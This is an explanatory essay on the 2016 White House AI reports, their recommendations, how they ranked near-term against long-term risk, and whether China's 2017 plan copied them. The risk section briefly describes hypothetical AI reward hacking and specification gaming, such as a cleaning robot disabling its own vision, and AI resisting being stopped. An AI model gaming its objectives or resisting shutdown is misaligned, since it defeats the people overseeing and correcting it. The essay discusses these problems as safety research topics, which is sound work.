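# The influence of the 2016 White House AI reports on national AI strategies and US safety policy

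## What were the 2016 White House reports on AI, and what did they recommend?

In late 2016, US President Barack Obama's administration published three reports on artificial intelligence (AI). Two, by the National Science and Technology Council, came out on October 12. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) (the policy report) covered the technology's uses, its risks and the government's role in both, and made 23 recommendations. *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016) (the research plan) set priorities for federally funded research. The Executive Office of the President's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016) (the jobs report) followed on December 20 and covered how automation might affect American workers and how policy should respond.

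Officials wrote the reports during a period of fast progress in machine learning, in which a program works out its own rule from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. On one popular image-recognition test, where people get about 5 percent wrong, the best program's error rate fell from 26 percent in 2011 to 3.5 percent in 2015. The National Science and Technology Council used the term "narrow AI" for such systems, which handle one kind of task, such as translation or image recognition. It used "general AI" for a notional future system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. Almost all the advice concerns narrow AI, because the council thought general AI was at least decades away.

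### How the White House prepared them

A subcommittee of the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), the White House body that coordinates science policy across federal agencies, wrote the policy report. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science, chartered the subcommittee in May 2016 to work on machine learning and AI. Ed Felten, the deputy US chief technology officer, and Michael Garris, a scientist at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, co-chaired it. Its members represented twenty departments and agencies, including the Department of Labor and the Central Intelligence Agency, and seven offices of the president's staff.

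OSTP ran the public consultation. Between May 24 and July 7 it held five workshops with universities and other partners:

- law and governance, in Seattle
- social good, in Washington
- the future of AI, in Palo Alto
- safety and control, in Pittsburgh
- social and economic effects, in New York

More than 2,000 people attended in person. OSTP also published a request for information, an open call for written comments, which drew 161 responses before it closed on July 22.

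The text reflects the consultation. Commenters broadly agreed that wide regulation of AI research or practice would be a mistake at that stage, and the subcommittee proposed none. Business leaders, technologists and economists asked for more federal research money, and the subcommittee recommended it. It is harder to know whether the comments changed anyone's mind. Respondents to such calls tend to have a stake in the subject, and the administration may well have leaned the same way already.

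The White House produced the reports quickly by government standards. The economists Agrawal and Goldfarb (2016), in *What to Learn from US Govt Strategy on AI*, pointed out that it announced the subcommittee on May 3 and had two reports, with a total of 25 recommendations, ready by mid-October.

### The 23 recommendations

The policy report's recommendations follow the order of its chapters, and they sort fairly cleanly by subject.

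| Subject | Numbers | What the subcommittee asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Public uses | 1–4 | Socially useful applications of AI; government data for training AI systems; more capacity in agencies that lack it; a network of AI practitioners across government |
| Regulation | 5–9 | Senior technical experts in regulatory decisions; staff exchanges; shared transport safety data; automated air traffic management; evolving rules for automated cars and drones |
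| Research and workforce | 10–15 | Monitoring of AI progress at home, abroad and in industry; more basic research; a study of the AI workforce; a follow-up report on jobs |
| Fairness and safety | 16–19 | Evidence that systems used in decisions about individuals are effective and fair; a review of grant terms; ethics teaching; a mature field of AI safety engineering |
| International relations and security | 20–23 | A strategy for engagement abroad; research exchange; joint planning for AI and cybersecurity; one policy on autonomous weapons |

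Nineteen of the 23 are for the federal government itself. The other four address institutions in general, industry, schools and universities, and professional societies.

The recommendations are mildly worded and often very general. Recommendation 13 reads, "The Federal government should prioritize basic and long-term AI research." Under Recommendation 11, the government should "monitor the state of AI in other countries ...", meaning achievements that might signal a large leap in capability. Under Recommendation 16, agencies that let AI make or inform important decisions about people should take "extra care" to ensure that the systems work and are fair.

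The last of these came from a worry about the commercial risk scores that some judges used in sentencing and bail hearings. Workshop speakers raised the scores repeatedly, and the news organization ProPublica had presented evidence that they were racially biased. The National Science and Technology Council stressed that a system can be biased even if its programmer is not, and borrowed an example from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt. Suppose a company trains a model to tell real names from fake ones. Fake names are often fanciful, so the model may learn that a first name that appears only once in the data is probably fake. That rule works well for the population as a whole. But a small ethnic group with its own first names will have more names that appear only once, so the model will wrongly flag its members more often. This happens even if the data are perfectly representative, because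 the group is small.

In Recommendation 17, the subcommittee asked federal agencies to review the terms of grants that state and local governments use to buy AI systems for decisions about individuals, so that the systems would be sufficiently transparent and come with evidence that they were effective and fair. This recommendation had more leverage than most because a grant condition can change what a police department or a court buys without any new law.

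On weapons, the subcommittee started from a November 2012 Defense Department directive that neither bans nor encourages weapons that select and attack targets on their own. The directive requires senior officials to approve such weapons before formal development and again before deployment. In Recommendation 23, the subcommittee asked the government to finish a single policy covering all agencies, consistent with international humanitarian law.

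### Regulation, one product at a time

The subcommittee treated AI as a component of products, many of which already have a regulator, and did not propose an AI law or an AI regulator. It advised officials to start by weighing the risks that AI reduces alongside those it adds. If a risk falls under existing rules, they should then check whether those rules already deal with it, and adapt them if they don't. Where a new requirement would raise costs or slow down a useful product, they should look for a way to reduce that burden without harming safety or fair competition.

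The policy report uses the Department of Transportation, which oversees both cars and aircraft, as its worked example. The department's aviation regulator had just adapted its rules for small drones. From August 29, 2016, operators could fly drones under 55 pounds for non-recreational purposes across the country, but only by day, no higher than 400 feet, within sight of a licensed operator and never over people. The department planned to loosen these limits as it gathered evidence of safe operation. It had not yet announced a route to fully autonomous flight.

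On September 20, 2016, the Department of Transportation issued guidance on self-driving cars rather than a new binding rule. The policy included a 15-point safety assessment for manufacturers and a model policy for the states. It also described the car safety regulator's existing powers, such as interpreting old rules flexibly, exempting unusual designs for testing and recalling unsafe vehicles, and discussed new powers the regulator might seek.

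Automated cars also show why old rules are hard to adapt. American roads have roughly one death for every 100 million vehicle miles, so an automated car must handle many rare situations to be as safe as human drivers. In some of them, it must break an ordinary rule, for example by crossing a double yellow line to avoid a crash. Machine-learning systems work best in situations that resemble their training data, and data on rare events were scarce. Commercial aviation shares incident reports across the industry, but carmakers had no comparable system, and recommendation 7 asked the department to work on one.

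Cars and aircraft are favorable examples for an approach that starts from existing rules, though, because each has a specialist regulator with long experience and real powers. The approach offers much less guidance on software that falls under no particular agency, or under several. The administration came close to conceding this in December, when the Executive Office of the President discussed algorithms that screen job applicants. It noted that employment law and the Fair Credit Reporting Act put some limits on the use of credit history in hiring, and added that further protections in statute or regulation might need exploring.

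### The research plan

On June 15, 2016, Felten's subcommittee asked for a separate plan for federal AI research. A task force led by Lynne Parker of the National Science Foundation and Jason Matheny, director of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, took on the work. The government had spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified research and development in AI-related technologies in 2015, and the preliminary estimate for 2016 was $1.2 billion.

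The task force's argument for public money is the standard economic one. A company that pays for basic research bears the whole cost, while everyone shares the benefit, so companies do too little of it. Government should therefore pay for the work that industry is likely to neglect. One of the task force's examples was the voice assistant Siri, which grew out of a program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) before Apple bought the company that was commercializing it. The research plan has seven strategies, in no order of importance:

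1. Invest in AI research for the long term, including work on general AI and on the theoretical limits of AI methods.
2. Develop better ways for people and AI systems to work together.
3. Study the ethical, legal and social implications of AI, and learn to design systems that respect them.
4. Make AI systems safe and secure. This runs from explainable results and protection against attack to value alignment, which means making a system's goals match what people intend.
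5. Build shared public datasets and test environments.
6. Measure AI systems with standards and benchmarks.
7. Find out what research workforce the country needs.

The only two formal recommendations are that agencies should draw up a joint framework for carrying out the first six strategies and, for the seventh, study the workforce.

The plan gives little guidance on spending. Agrawal and Goldfarb objected that the task force listed many research topics without separating those that companies would fund anyway from those that needed government funding, although its whole argument depended on that distinction. They allowed that this failure might be excusable because the line between basic and commercial research in AI had become so blurred. The National Science and Technology Council also said it did not intend to set research agendas for individual agencies or policy on the use of AI. Later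 administrations updated the plan in 2019 and 2023.

### The jobs report

Recommendation 15 called for a follow-up study of automation by the end of the year. Staff from five White House offices, including the Council of Economic Advisers, wrote the study. Their main finding was that automation would probably do the most harm to people with low pay and little education, and that the amount of harm would depend as much on policy as on technology.

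The jobs report estimates that 9 to 47 percent of jobs are at risk from automation over the next decade or two. The range is wide mostly because researchers counted different things. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University had experts judge whether technology could take over whole occupations, and arrived at 47 percent. Researchers at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, looked at the separate tasks within each job. Since most jobs mix tasks that a machine can do with tasks that it can't, they put only 9 percent at risk of disappearing entirely.

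The two methods agreed more closely on which workers were exposed. Using the Oxford estimates, the White House economists calculated that 83 percent of jobs paying under $20 an hour would come under pressure from automation, against 4 percent of those paying more than $40. The chart behind these percentages labels its axis as the median probability of automation, not a share of jobs, so they are best read as a ranking. The OECD researchers found that 44 percent of American workers without a high school degree held highly automatable jobs, against 1 percent of those with a bachelor's degree.

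The economists made their own estimate for driving jobs. For each driving occupation, they judged what share of jobs automated vehicles could replace or greatly change, given the drivers' other duties. School bus drivers also look after children, so the economists counted only 30 to 40 percent of their jobs as threatened, compared with 80 to 100 percent for heavy truck drivers. In total, they estimated that 2.2 to 3.1 million of about 3.7 million driving jobs were threatened. This estimate does not account for new jobs, and the economists warned that the change could take decades.

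The policy advice came under three headings: invest in AI, educate and train people for future jobs, and support workers through the transition so that they share in the gains. It was more concrete than anything in the October reports. The White House team calculated that increasing federal job-training money six-fold, from about $3 billion to $18 billion a year, would retrain another 2.5 million people annually. The team backed wage insurance, which would replace up to half of the pay a displaced worker loses by taking a worse-paid job, as well as stronger unemployment insurance and a higher minimum wage. It argued against replacing existing welfare programs with a universal basic income, an unconditional cash payment to everyone, saying this would mean giving up on keeping people in work.

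Much of this was already on the administration's agenda, and AI was an additional argument for it. Obama had proposed wage insurance and two free years of community college before the AI initiative began. The team acknowledged that most of its strategies would matter with or without AI, which makes the advice less dependent on uncertain forecasts.

### What the reports could not do

None of the three reports created a legal duty for any company or appropriated any money. Recommendation 12, the one addressed to industry, asks firms to work with the government to keep it informed of their progress, with no penalty if they decline. The National Science and Technology Council wanted a steady increase in research funding but named no sum, and only Congress could have provided the money. The training and insurance proposals in the jobs report also required Congress to act.

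The Obama administration also had little time to carry out the recommendations. Donald Trump won the presidential election on November 8 and took office on January 20, 2017, a hundred days after the October reports and one month after the jobs report. The White House delivered the follow-up study on time, but several other recommendations, including regular monitoring of AI progress and the workforce study, were left to NSTC subcommittees that would now answer to a different president. The Executive Office of the President described the economic response as a challenge "for the next Administration and its successors". In December, Agrawal and Goldfarb wrote that the new administration would decide which of the October reports' recommendations to follow, if any.

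## How did the reports rank near-term and long-term risk, and did that ranking last?

The Obama White House ranked near-term risk above long-term risk. In October 2016 the National Science and Technology Council acknowledged the fear that machines might one day escape human control, but advised that such concerns "should not be the main driver of public policy for AI". Federal research plans in 2019 and 2023 kept roughly the same order, but the forecast behind it has held up much less well.

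### The argument in four steps

Some people fear that an AI system good enough at designing AI systems could build a better one, which could build a better one still, until machines far surpassed people. Writers call this an "intelligence explosion" or "singularity". If such machines also controlled critical systems, the National Science and Technology Council wrote, people might lose control of their future at best and die out at worst. The council thought it far from certain that an explosion was likely or even possible. It also considered it plausible that machine intelligence would pass the human level and keep improving gradually.

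From there it reasoned its way to policy:

1. General AI is at least decades away.
2. The right policies for the near and medium term are "almost exactly the same" whether or not the fears of superintelligence are justified.
3. Those fears should therefore have little impact on current policy.
4. The best way to prepare is to tackle the security, privacy and safety problems that already exist, while funding some research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them.

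For the first step, the council relied on what it called the consensus of private-sector experts, and on history. Researchers had spent decades trying to widen narrow AI into general AI and had made little headway. The AI pioneer Herb Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would outplay people at chess within ten years, and it took forty. The research plan of the same day, NITRD's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, has more careful wording: there was "no general consensus", although most AI researchers believed general AI was still decades away. (NITRD is the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development program, which coordinates federal computing research.)

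The argument depends mostly on its second step. If that step is true, officials can act without first settling the dispute about superintelligence. Otherwise, the third step doesn't follow, and they have to ask how likely the fears are to come true.

### Would the policies really be the same?

The case for funding safety research is largely the same whether or not fears about superintelligence are justified. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of general AI, collected excerpts from the public consultation that support this in *White House submissions and report on AI safety*. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a professional society, told the White House that most AI researchers were skeptical about superintelligence, but in the same letter it called for a new, funded discipline of AI safety engineering.

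Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* had done much to spread the fear, proposed four research topics for long-term concerns:

- scalable oversight, or keeping a system on track when people can rarely check its work
- interruptibility, or making sure a system has no incentive to resist being stopped
- reward hacking, in which a system satisfies the letter of its objective in a destructive way
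- value learning, or working out what users want without asking them directly

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper by researchers at Google and elsewhere on practical faults in machine learning, also covers scalable oversight and reward hacking. People who disagreed about superintelligence wanted much of the same research.

The claim is much weaker for rules, such as a duty to tell the government about very large training runs, the computing jobs that produce new models. If general AI is remote, this duty is mostly paperwork, because the size of a run matters little to a regulator when even a small model can produce a biased bail score or steer a car badly. But it is a basic precaution if larger runs might produce powerful general systems, since the run is one of the earliest points at which an outsider could see one coming.

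Similarly, a government that expects only narrow AI will test each product for its intended use, as transport regulators do with cars. It has little reason to test for dangerous capabilities before release, such as a translation program's ability to help someone build a weapon. President Biden's 2023 executive order required some developers to report large training runs and safety test results.

If a precaution costs *c* and would prevent a loss *L* that otherwise has probability *p*, it is worth taking when *pL* is greater than *c*. The best policy stays the same whatever *p* is only if every available precaution is either worth taking for the present harms it prevents, or not worth taking even if the fears are right. Better security and more expert staff meet the first condition. Research on confining a superintelligent machine meets neither, which is presumably why the council wrote "almost".

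The council has a good defense. It limited its claim to the near and medium term, and in 2016 a precaution could be right in principle but too early to be useful. The celebrated systems of that year were narrow ones such as AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. A reporting rule drafted with AlphaGo in mind could easily have measured the wrong thing, and there were no established tests for dangerous general capabilities. So the second step was probably close to true when the council wrote it. But a claim like this holds only for a time, and the council set no date or threshold for reviewing it.

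### Watching for general AI

The nearest thing to an expiry date was a plan to watch for warning signs. At the workshops, officials asked researchers how a government could recognize that general AI was approaching. As the National Science and Technology Council reported, they got three kinds of answer:

- **Broader tasks.** A single system gradually handles a wider range of less structured work. One milestone would be a robot as good as a person at all routine housecleaning.
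- **Unified methods.** One method comes to cover applications that used to need several.
- **Solutions to specific technical problems.** Researchers most often named transfer learning, which lets a system apply what it learned on one task to others. A model trained to translate English into Spanish might then quickly learn to translate Chinese into French, or to write poetry in Russian.

In Recommendation 10, the council asked its AI subcommittee to track these milestones, revise the list as expert opinion changed, report regularly to senior officials and consider reporting to the public. Recommendations 11 and 12 called for the government to monitor other countries' progress too, and for companies to tell it if they expected to reach a milestone soon. None of the three tied any action to the milestones. The council also recognized that monitoring depended on openness. Most basic research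 came from academics and from commercial labs that regularly published their findings, and the council warned that competition might make the labs more secretive.

Two of the three signs have since largely appeared. A single large language model can now translate between all those languages and write the Russian poem, and one general approach, training large neural networks on enormous amounts of data, has replaced the specialized techniques once used in many fields. Household robots have developed more slowly. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) still lists watching for "important technology milestones" among the subcommittee's duties, though this doesn't show that the subcommittee ever warned anyone.

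The council took long-term risk more seriously in its technical passages than its ranking suggested. It reprinted a long extract from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". The paper's first author, Dario Amodei, spoke at the safety workshop and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Amodei and his colleagues considered how to stop a hypothetical cleaning robot from going wrong in five ways. It might knock over a vase because that is faster than going around it. If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it might switch off its own vision. It should throw away candy wrappers but not stray cellphones, and it can't ask the owner every time. It should experiment with mopping but never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Habits it learned on a factory floor might be dangerous in an office.

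The research plan went further. In two sentences, NITRD raised the possibility of "recursive self-improvement", in which software makes substantial changes to itself, and called for four lines of research:

- systems that monitor whether their behavior still fits their designers' original goals
- confinement, which keeps a system from release while people evaluate it
- value learning
- value frameworks that provably resist self-modification

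This is closer to Bostrom's worries than any of the policy report's 23 recommendations is. Three of Bostrom's four topics appear in the October documents, but that doesn't show that they came from his letter. "Concrete Problems" was already in circulation when the consultation closed.

### How people took it in 2016

President Obama gave much the same view in an interview with Joi Ito, the director of the MIT Media Lab. According to MIT News, *Wired* published it on October 12, the day the reports came out. Obama said that general AI was still "a reasonably long way away" and that he had told his national security team to worry more about near-term threats. In the passage MIRI quoted, he also saw "some prudence in thinking about benchmarks" that would show general intelligence was on the horizon. He thought that if it took three or five decades to arrive, "our kids, or our grandkids" would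 see it coming and figure it out.

MIRI called the policy report "very promising" and singled out the advice to invest in research on longer-term capabilities. MIRI wasn't neutral, since the council had cited a paper that MIRI counted as its own. Although MIRI existed because of the long-term risk, it seems to have cared more about the recognition than about the report's advice that officials give that risk little weight.

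Other respondents wanted the government to pay the subject even less attention. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, argued that officials should avoid alarming language unless the risk could be quantified. The US Chamber of Commerce said that fears of rogue AI rest on the idea that machines can become sentient. But Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on sentience, because a robot with a badly chosen objective could cover up messes to earn its reward without being conscious.

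Andrew Critch of MIRI raised a more serious challenge to the council's fourth step. He wrote that machine-learning researchers tend to build something and see what happens, which is often quicker than working out the result in advance. He thought this approach useful for the time being but wrong for superintelligent machines, and wanted researchers to learn from computer security, where people spend much of their effort trying to break their own systems. At the safety workshop, Andrew Moore, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, advised listing the possible bad outcomes and writing a test to rule out each one. That is sensible for a program that captions photographs, but a system that is very good at getting around constraints may find a route that nobody listed. If Critch was right, practice on present risks teaches researchers some useful skills but also some habits that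 would be bad for work on superintelligent machines.

### The safety chapter in three versions

The research plan makes it possible to follow the ranking across three administrations, because each version has a chapter on safety and security.

| | 2016 | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term danger | Software that improves itself | The same | "Existential risk" from general AI, whether through self-modification or other means |
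| Research on it | Self-monitoring, confinement, value learning, resistant values | The same, word for word | More research, with no topics specified |
| Other long-term risks listed with it | None | None | Deep dependence on AI; specification gaming |
| New elsewhere in the chapter | – | Containment; safety methods that keep up with AI's capability | How much testing is enough before release; testing of very large models |

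The Trump administration's 2019 update kept the self-improvement paragraph intact, perhaps more from inertia than conviction. When the government asked for comments on the 2016 plan, none of the nearly 50 responses called for dropping any of its strategies, according to the National Science and Technology Council. The council did add a passage on containing AI systems and on measuring the safety of "increasingly powerful systems". But none of the efforts it listed as progress on safety since 2016 concerned software that rewrites itself. They were three programs to defend AI against attacks, new guidance on automated vehicles and a Defense Department commitment to ethics and safety.

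When the Biden administration asked for comments on the next version, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, questioned the division between near-term and long-term risk in its *RFI Response* (2022) and described their relative importance as an unresolved debate. It cited a paper by Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas that argues for an "incompletely theorized agreement" on AI policy, meaning that people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. The council's second step was similar, but the council treated common policies as a reason to set one camp's concerns aside, whereas Stix and Maas saw them as a reason for the two camps to work together.

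The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute also pointed out that some safety work may still apply as AI becomes more advanced, while other work may need redesigning. This matters for the fourth step, because fixing today's problems prepares a government for later ones only as far as the fixes still apply. The institute didn't estimate how much of the work would still apply.

In May 2023 the National Science and Technology Council rewrote the chapter. The council explicitly named existential risk, which it had not done in either earlier version, and wrote that long-term risks "are difficult to quantify currently and need additional research". But it dropped the four research topics from 2016 and added nothing as specific in their place. Most of the chapter still dealt with testing, software verification and attacks on AI systems, so the old ranking held for research, though less firmly.

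Near-term and long-term risks are hard to separate. The 2023 list of long-term risks includes specification gaming, in which a system meets its numerical targets without doing the job. This is essentially the cleaning robot's reward hacking, which the council presented in 2016 as a practical problem for engineers. The difference between the two cases is how much damage the system can do.

### The twenty-year forecast

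John Holdren, the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Megan Smith, the US chief technology officer, who signed the policy report's cover letter, wrote that machines were "very unlikely" to match or exceed broad human intelligence in the next 20 years, or before October 2036. But the National Science and Technology Council cited a survey of AI researchers, by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, in which half the respondents gave at least even odds of human-level AI by 2040.

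The dates are four years apart, so the two statements don't strictly contradict each other. But anyone who accepts both must think that nearly all of the chance before 2040 falls in the last four years, and it is hard to see why it would. The council had reason to discount the survey. It cited one review in which forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips, and another of 95 AI predictions made since 1950, most of which put general AI within the next 20 years. Both reviews are good reason to distrust any predicted date for general AI, including a late one.

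Half the forecast period has now passed, and some leading researchers would reject the forecast. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expects general AI within two to three years, according to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). His colleague Shane Legg has given a 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*.

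Legg's "minimal AGI" covers less than the council's "general AI". He defined it as an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. Full AGI would cover the whole range of human cognition, including feats such as developing new scientific theories, and he expected it three to six years after minimal AGI. If minimal AGI arrived in 2028, full AGI would follow between 2031 and 2034, still within the period Holdren and Smith had in mind.

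Hassabis and Legg both co-founded DeepMind and may be too optimistic. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with the previous 18 months of progress and found that most forecasters, including AI experts, had expected progress to be slower than it was. The leaders of AI companies were the main exception, and they were only a little too optimistic.

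Holdren and Smith could still be right, since 2036 is ten years off. But the case for ranking long-term risk so low depended on their forecast more than the council admitted. In 2016, reporting large training runs and testing for dangerous capabilities could wait because general AI seemed distant. If Legg is even roughly right, a government that waits for certainty could easily act too late.

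## Did other countries model their AI strategies on the 2016 reports?

Other countries probably did not, for the most part, model their AI strategies on the 2016 reports. The British and European reports of 2016 came too early to be copies, and there is little evidence of a link to Canada's 2017 strategy. China is the strongest case. The White House reports may well have helped persuade the Chinese government that it needed a national AI plan, but much of what is distinctive in that plan originated in China.

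### What would count as evidence

A national AI strategy written before the 2016 reports could not have been modeled on them, but one that appeared a year later was not necessarily influenced by them.

Similar content is harder to judge, because its weight as evidence depends on how unusual the shared items are. A teacher would suspect copying if two students both dated the start of the French Revolution to 1798, but not if both gave the correct year, 1789. Almost any government that thinks about AI will want more research and more trained people, so a match on those points is weak evidence of copying. A match on an odd term or an unusual target would be much stronger evidence.

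A citation shows that the drafters knew about a document, but they may have taken nothing from it. Testimony from the drafters would be the best evidence of influence. Outside experts can help, but they usually rely on the same dates, similarities and citations as everyone else, so their opinions aren't fully independent evidence.

A foreign report can influence a government as a model, from which drafters take their content, or as a prompt, which convinces the government that it needs its own plan. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 prompted the United States to spend far more on science, but US officials did not copy Soviet science policy.

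### Two reports that came too early

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016) appeared on October 12, the same day as the first two White House reports. The committee had launched its inquiry in March, before the White House announced its own AI initiative, and on September 13 it ordered the report to be printed. It took up the subject because the British government, when asked, couldn't produce a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy.

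The British committee mentions *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, but it was referring to the review that the Office of Science and Technology Policy had launched that May under the same title. Its footnote leads to the public consultation. A simple count of citations would therefore include a link to the report, which the committee could not have read.

Even earlier, the European Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs published a draft report on civil-law rules for robots on May 31, 2016, a week after the first White House workshop. *Achieving a 'Good AI Society'* (Roberts, Cowls and colleagues, 2021) identified this draft as the European Union's first document on governing AI. American ideas could in principle have influenced the modified version that the full Parliament adopted in February 2017, but the draft already contained the committee's main proposals.

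Oxford researchers Cath, Wachter and colleagues (2017) compared the American, British and European reports in *Artificial Intelligence and the ‘Good Society’* and wrote that the three "might have been prepared independently". But all three sets of officials valued transparency, accountability and a positive effect on the economy and society, and wanted government, industry and researchers to cooperate. The British and Americans also both favored light regulation and regarded international humanitarian law as the right framework for autonomous weapons.

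The reports differed more in the institutions they proposed. The Americans relied on existing regulators. The European committee wanted a new robotics and AI agency and a register of smart robots, and it considered a tax to replace revenue lost to automation. Cath and colleagues traced the committee's focus on robots to earlier European research on robot law. The British committee wanted a standing commission on AI at the Alan Turing Institute, the national center for data science, to propose principles and encourage public debate.

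Cath and colleagues also found that none of the three reports set out a long-term vision of the society that AI should serve. So governments that weren't copying one another still shared many priorities and this omission. That gives a rough measure of how much similarity to expect without copying.

### The case that China copied

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on July 20, 2017, nine months after the October reports. The best-known argument that the plan copied the reports is *China Is Using America's Own Plan to Dominate the Future* (2017), a *Foreign Policy* article from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It compares the two countries' policies in a four-item checklist and marks each item "Check". It adds that a reader could be forgiven for thinking the Chinese drafters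 had the White House reports on their desks.

The same checklist can be applied to the two reports that came too early. The Chinese column below uses the English translation by Creemers, Webster and colleagues (2017), in *Full Translation*.

| Checklist item | China's plan, July 2017 | British committee, October 2016 | European draft, May 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More investment in research | Long-term support for frontier research | A national robotics strategy with financial support | Significant funding for AI and robotics research |
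| Government and industry working together | Joint innovation by companies, universities and research institutes | A standing AI commission with members from industry | Joint work with standards organizations |
| More skilled people | Recruitment and training of top AI talent | A government plan for digital skills | Digital skills, especially for women |
| Action on risk and disruption | Ethical norms, safety controls and attention to changes in employment | Less bias, more transparency and better testing | Liability rules and monitoring of job trends |

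The match is not exact. The British committee, for example, asked for money without stressing the long term. But two documents that can't have been copied from the 2016 reports meet nearly all the criteria, so the fact that China's strategy meets all of them is weak evidence of copying.

The *Foreign Policy* article also claims that the likeness extends to "many specific policy details and recommendations", which would matter much more if true. Its main example, however, is that both governments wanted to help workers displaced by automation, a concern the European committee shared. The article was also written to make a point in Washington, where the new administration was neglecting its predecessor's plans, and that neglect looked worse if China was using them.

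### What the American reports did not contain

China's 2017 plan has a timetable, with a minimum size for the AI industry at each stage:

| By | Core AI industry | Related industries | China's intended position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 150 billion RMB | 1 trillion RMB | In step with the most advanced countries |
| 2025 | 400 billion RMB | 5 trillion RMB | World-leading in some technologies |
| 2030 | 1 trillion RMB | 10 trillion RMB | The world's primary AI innovation center |

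One trillion RMB was worth about $150 billion at the time. The core industry would have to grow about 21 percent a year for ten years to get from the first target to the last.

The White House reports contain no output targets and no date by which the United States should lead the world. Agrawal and Goldfarb pointed out in December 2016 that the text of the October reports never mentions China. The research plan does include charts showing that China had overtaken the United States in publications on deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind most recent progress. But the task force wrote only that the United States no longer led in publication numbers, and it drew no conclusion about competition. The State Council, by contrast, described AI as a new focus of international competition in the opening section of its plan.

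The National Science and Technology Council had proposed no AI law, while China's State Council wanted a first set of AI laws, regulations and ethical norms by 2025, along with the ability to assess and control the security of AI systems. The State Council also planned to use AI to maintain social stability, including by detecting changes in the psychology of groups, and to share advances between civilian and military projects.

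The research agenda is the best evidence of where the drafters found their material. In December 2016 Pan (2016), in *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0*, proposed a new stage of AI research suited to China's needs. Pan Yunhe, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, listed these topics among the paper's keywords:

- big data
- crowd intelligence
- cross-media
- hybrids of human and machine intelligence
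- autonomous intelligent systems

The State Council's research goals for 2020 name the same five, although the translators wrote "swarm" where Pan's English text has "crowd". Only the combination of people and machines has an obvious counterpart among the seven strategies in the American research plan. The match is useful evidence because a drafter who started from the White House documents would be unlikely to arrive at that list. In November 2017 the Chinese government also appointed Pan to lead a 27-member committee to advise on the plan, according to CSET's *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee*.

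Pan's paper came out two months after the October reports, so the dates don't rule out American influence. But any influence would have to be very general, because the paper's topics show so little sign of it.

### What else could have led to China's plan

China had AI policies before the White House published its 2016 reports. The Wilson Center (2017), another Washington think tank, counted two plans with a focus on AI that China's central planning agencies had released by March 2017. The first was a five-year robotics plan from April 2016. The second was a three-year AI plan under "Internet Plus", a program to spread digital technology through the economy. It came out in May 2016, five months before the American research plan. In 2017, the State Council listed the three-year plan among the foundations it was building on. Made in China 2025, a program launched in May 2015, aimed to make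 the country less dependent on foreign technology.

In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol at Go, an ancient Chinese game. Brookings' *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence* dates an "artificial intelligence fever" in China to a little over a year before the 2017 plan, which fits the timing of the match. In August 2016, two months before the White House reports, the staff of China's top military body published a commentary that treated AlphaGo's win as proof of what AI could do for command and war-gaming.

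The people who translated China's 2017 AI plan explained it by factors within the Chinese system, and none of them credited the White House reports. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), Rogier Creemers called the plan a legacy of central planning. He wrote that Chinese planners start from one fundamental tension in society, currently between people's material needs and the country's lagging productivity, and derive smaller problems from it. He compared the result to a list for Santa, with some passages included mainly to keep parts of the bureaucracy happy. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster thought that the Ministry of Science and Technology, whose influence was waning, had driven the plan to stay relevant.

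These explanations account for the plan's existence, and for much of its shape, without an American contribution. They don't rule one out, since a ministry looking for a cause to promote could have found foreign reports very useful.

### Did the American reports prompt China to act?

Elsa Kania, a CNAS fellow who helped translate the plan, gave the most direct testimony of American influence. She told the *New York Times* that the American plans and policies of 2016 were "seemingly the impetus" for China's national strategy (Metz, 2018, *As China marches forward on artificial intelligence, US is silent*). Her view deserves weight because she followed Chinese AI policy closely, but she didn't draft the plan, and "seemingly" suggests an inference. Her statement also gives the *Foreign Policy* article little independent support, because both came from the same think tank.

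Her later account, in a paper for the Hoover Institution, is more measured. She wrote that worry about the superiority of Western AI, which AlphaGo had demonstrated, helped bring about state support "to some extent". She added that the first steps toward an American strategy also appeared to have increased Beijing's fear of falling behind. Her footnote for this passage cites the American research plan. She therefore presents the early American steps as one of at least two prompts for Chinese state support.

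Chinese drafters almost certainly knew about the White House reports. Gregory Allen's *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (CNAS, 2019) reported that Chinese government organizations routinely translate and analyze American government reports on AI. Allen made four trips to China in the second half of 2018 to meet officials, military researchers and company executives.

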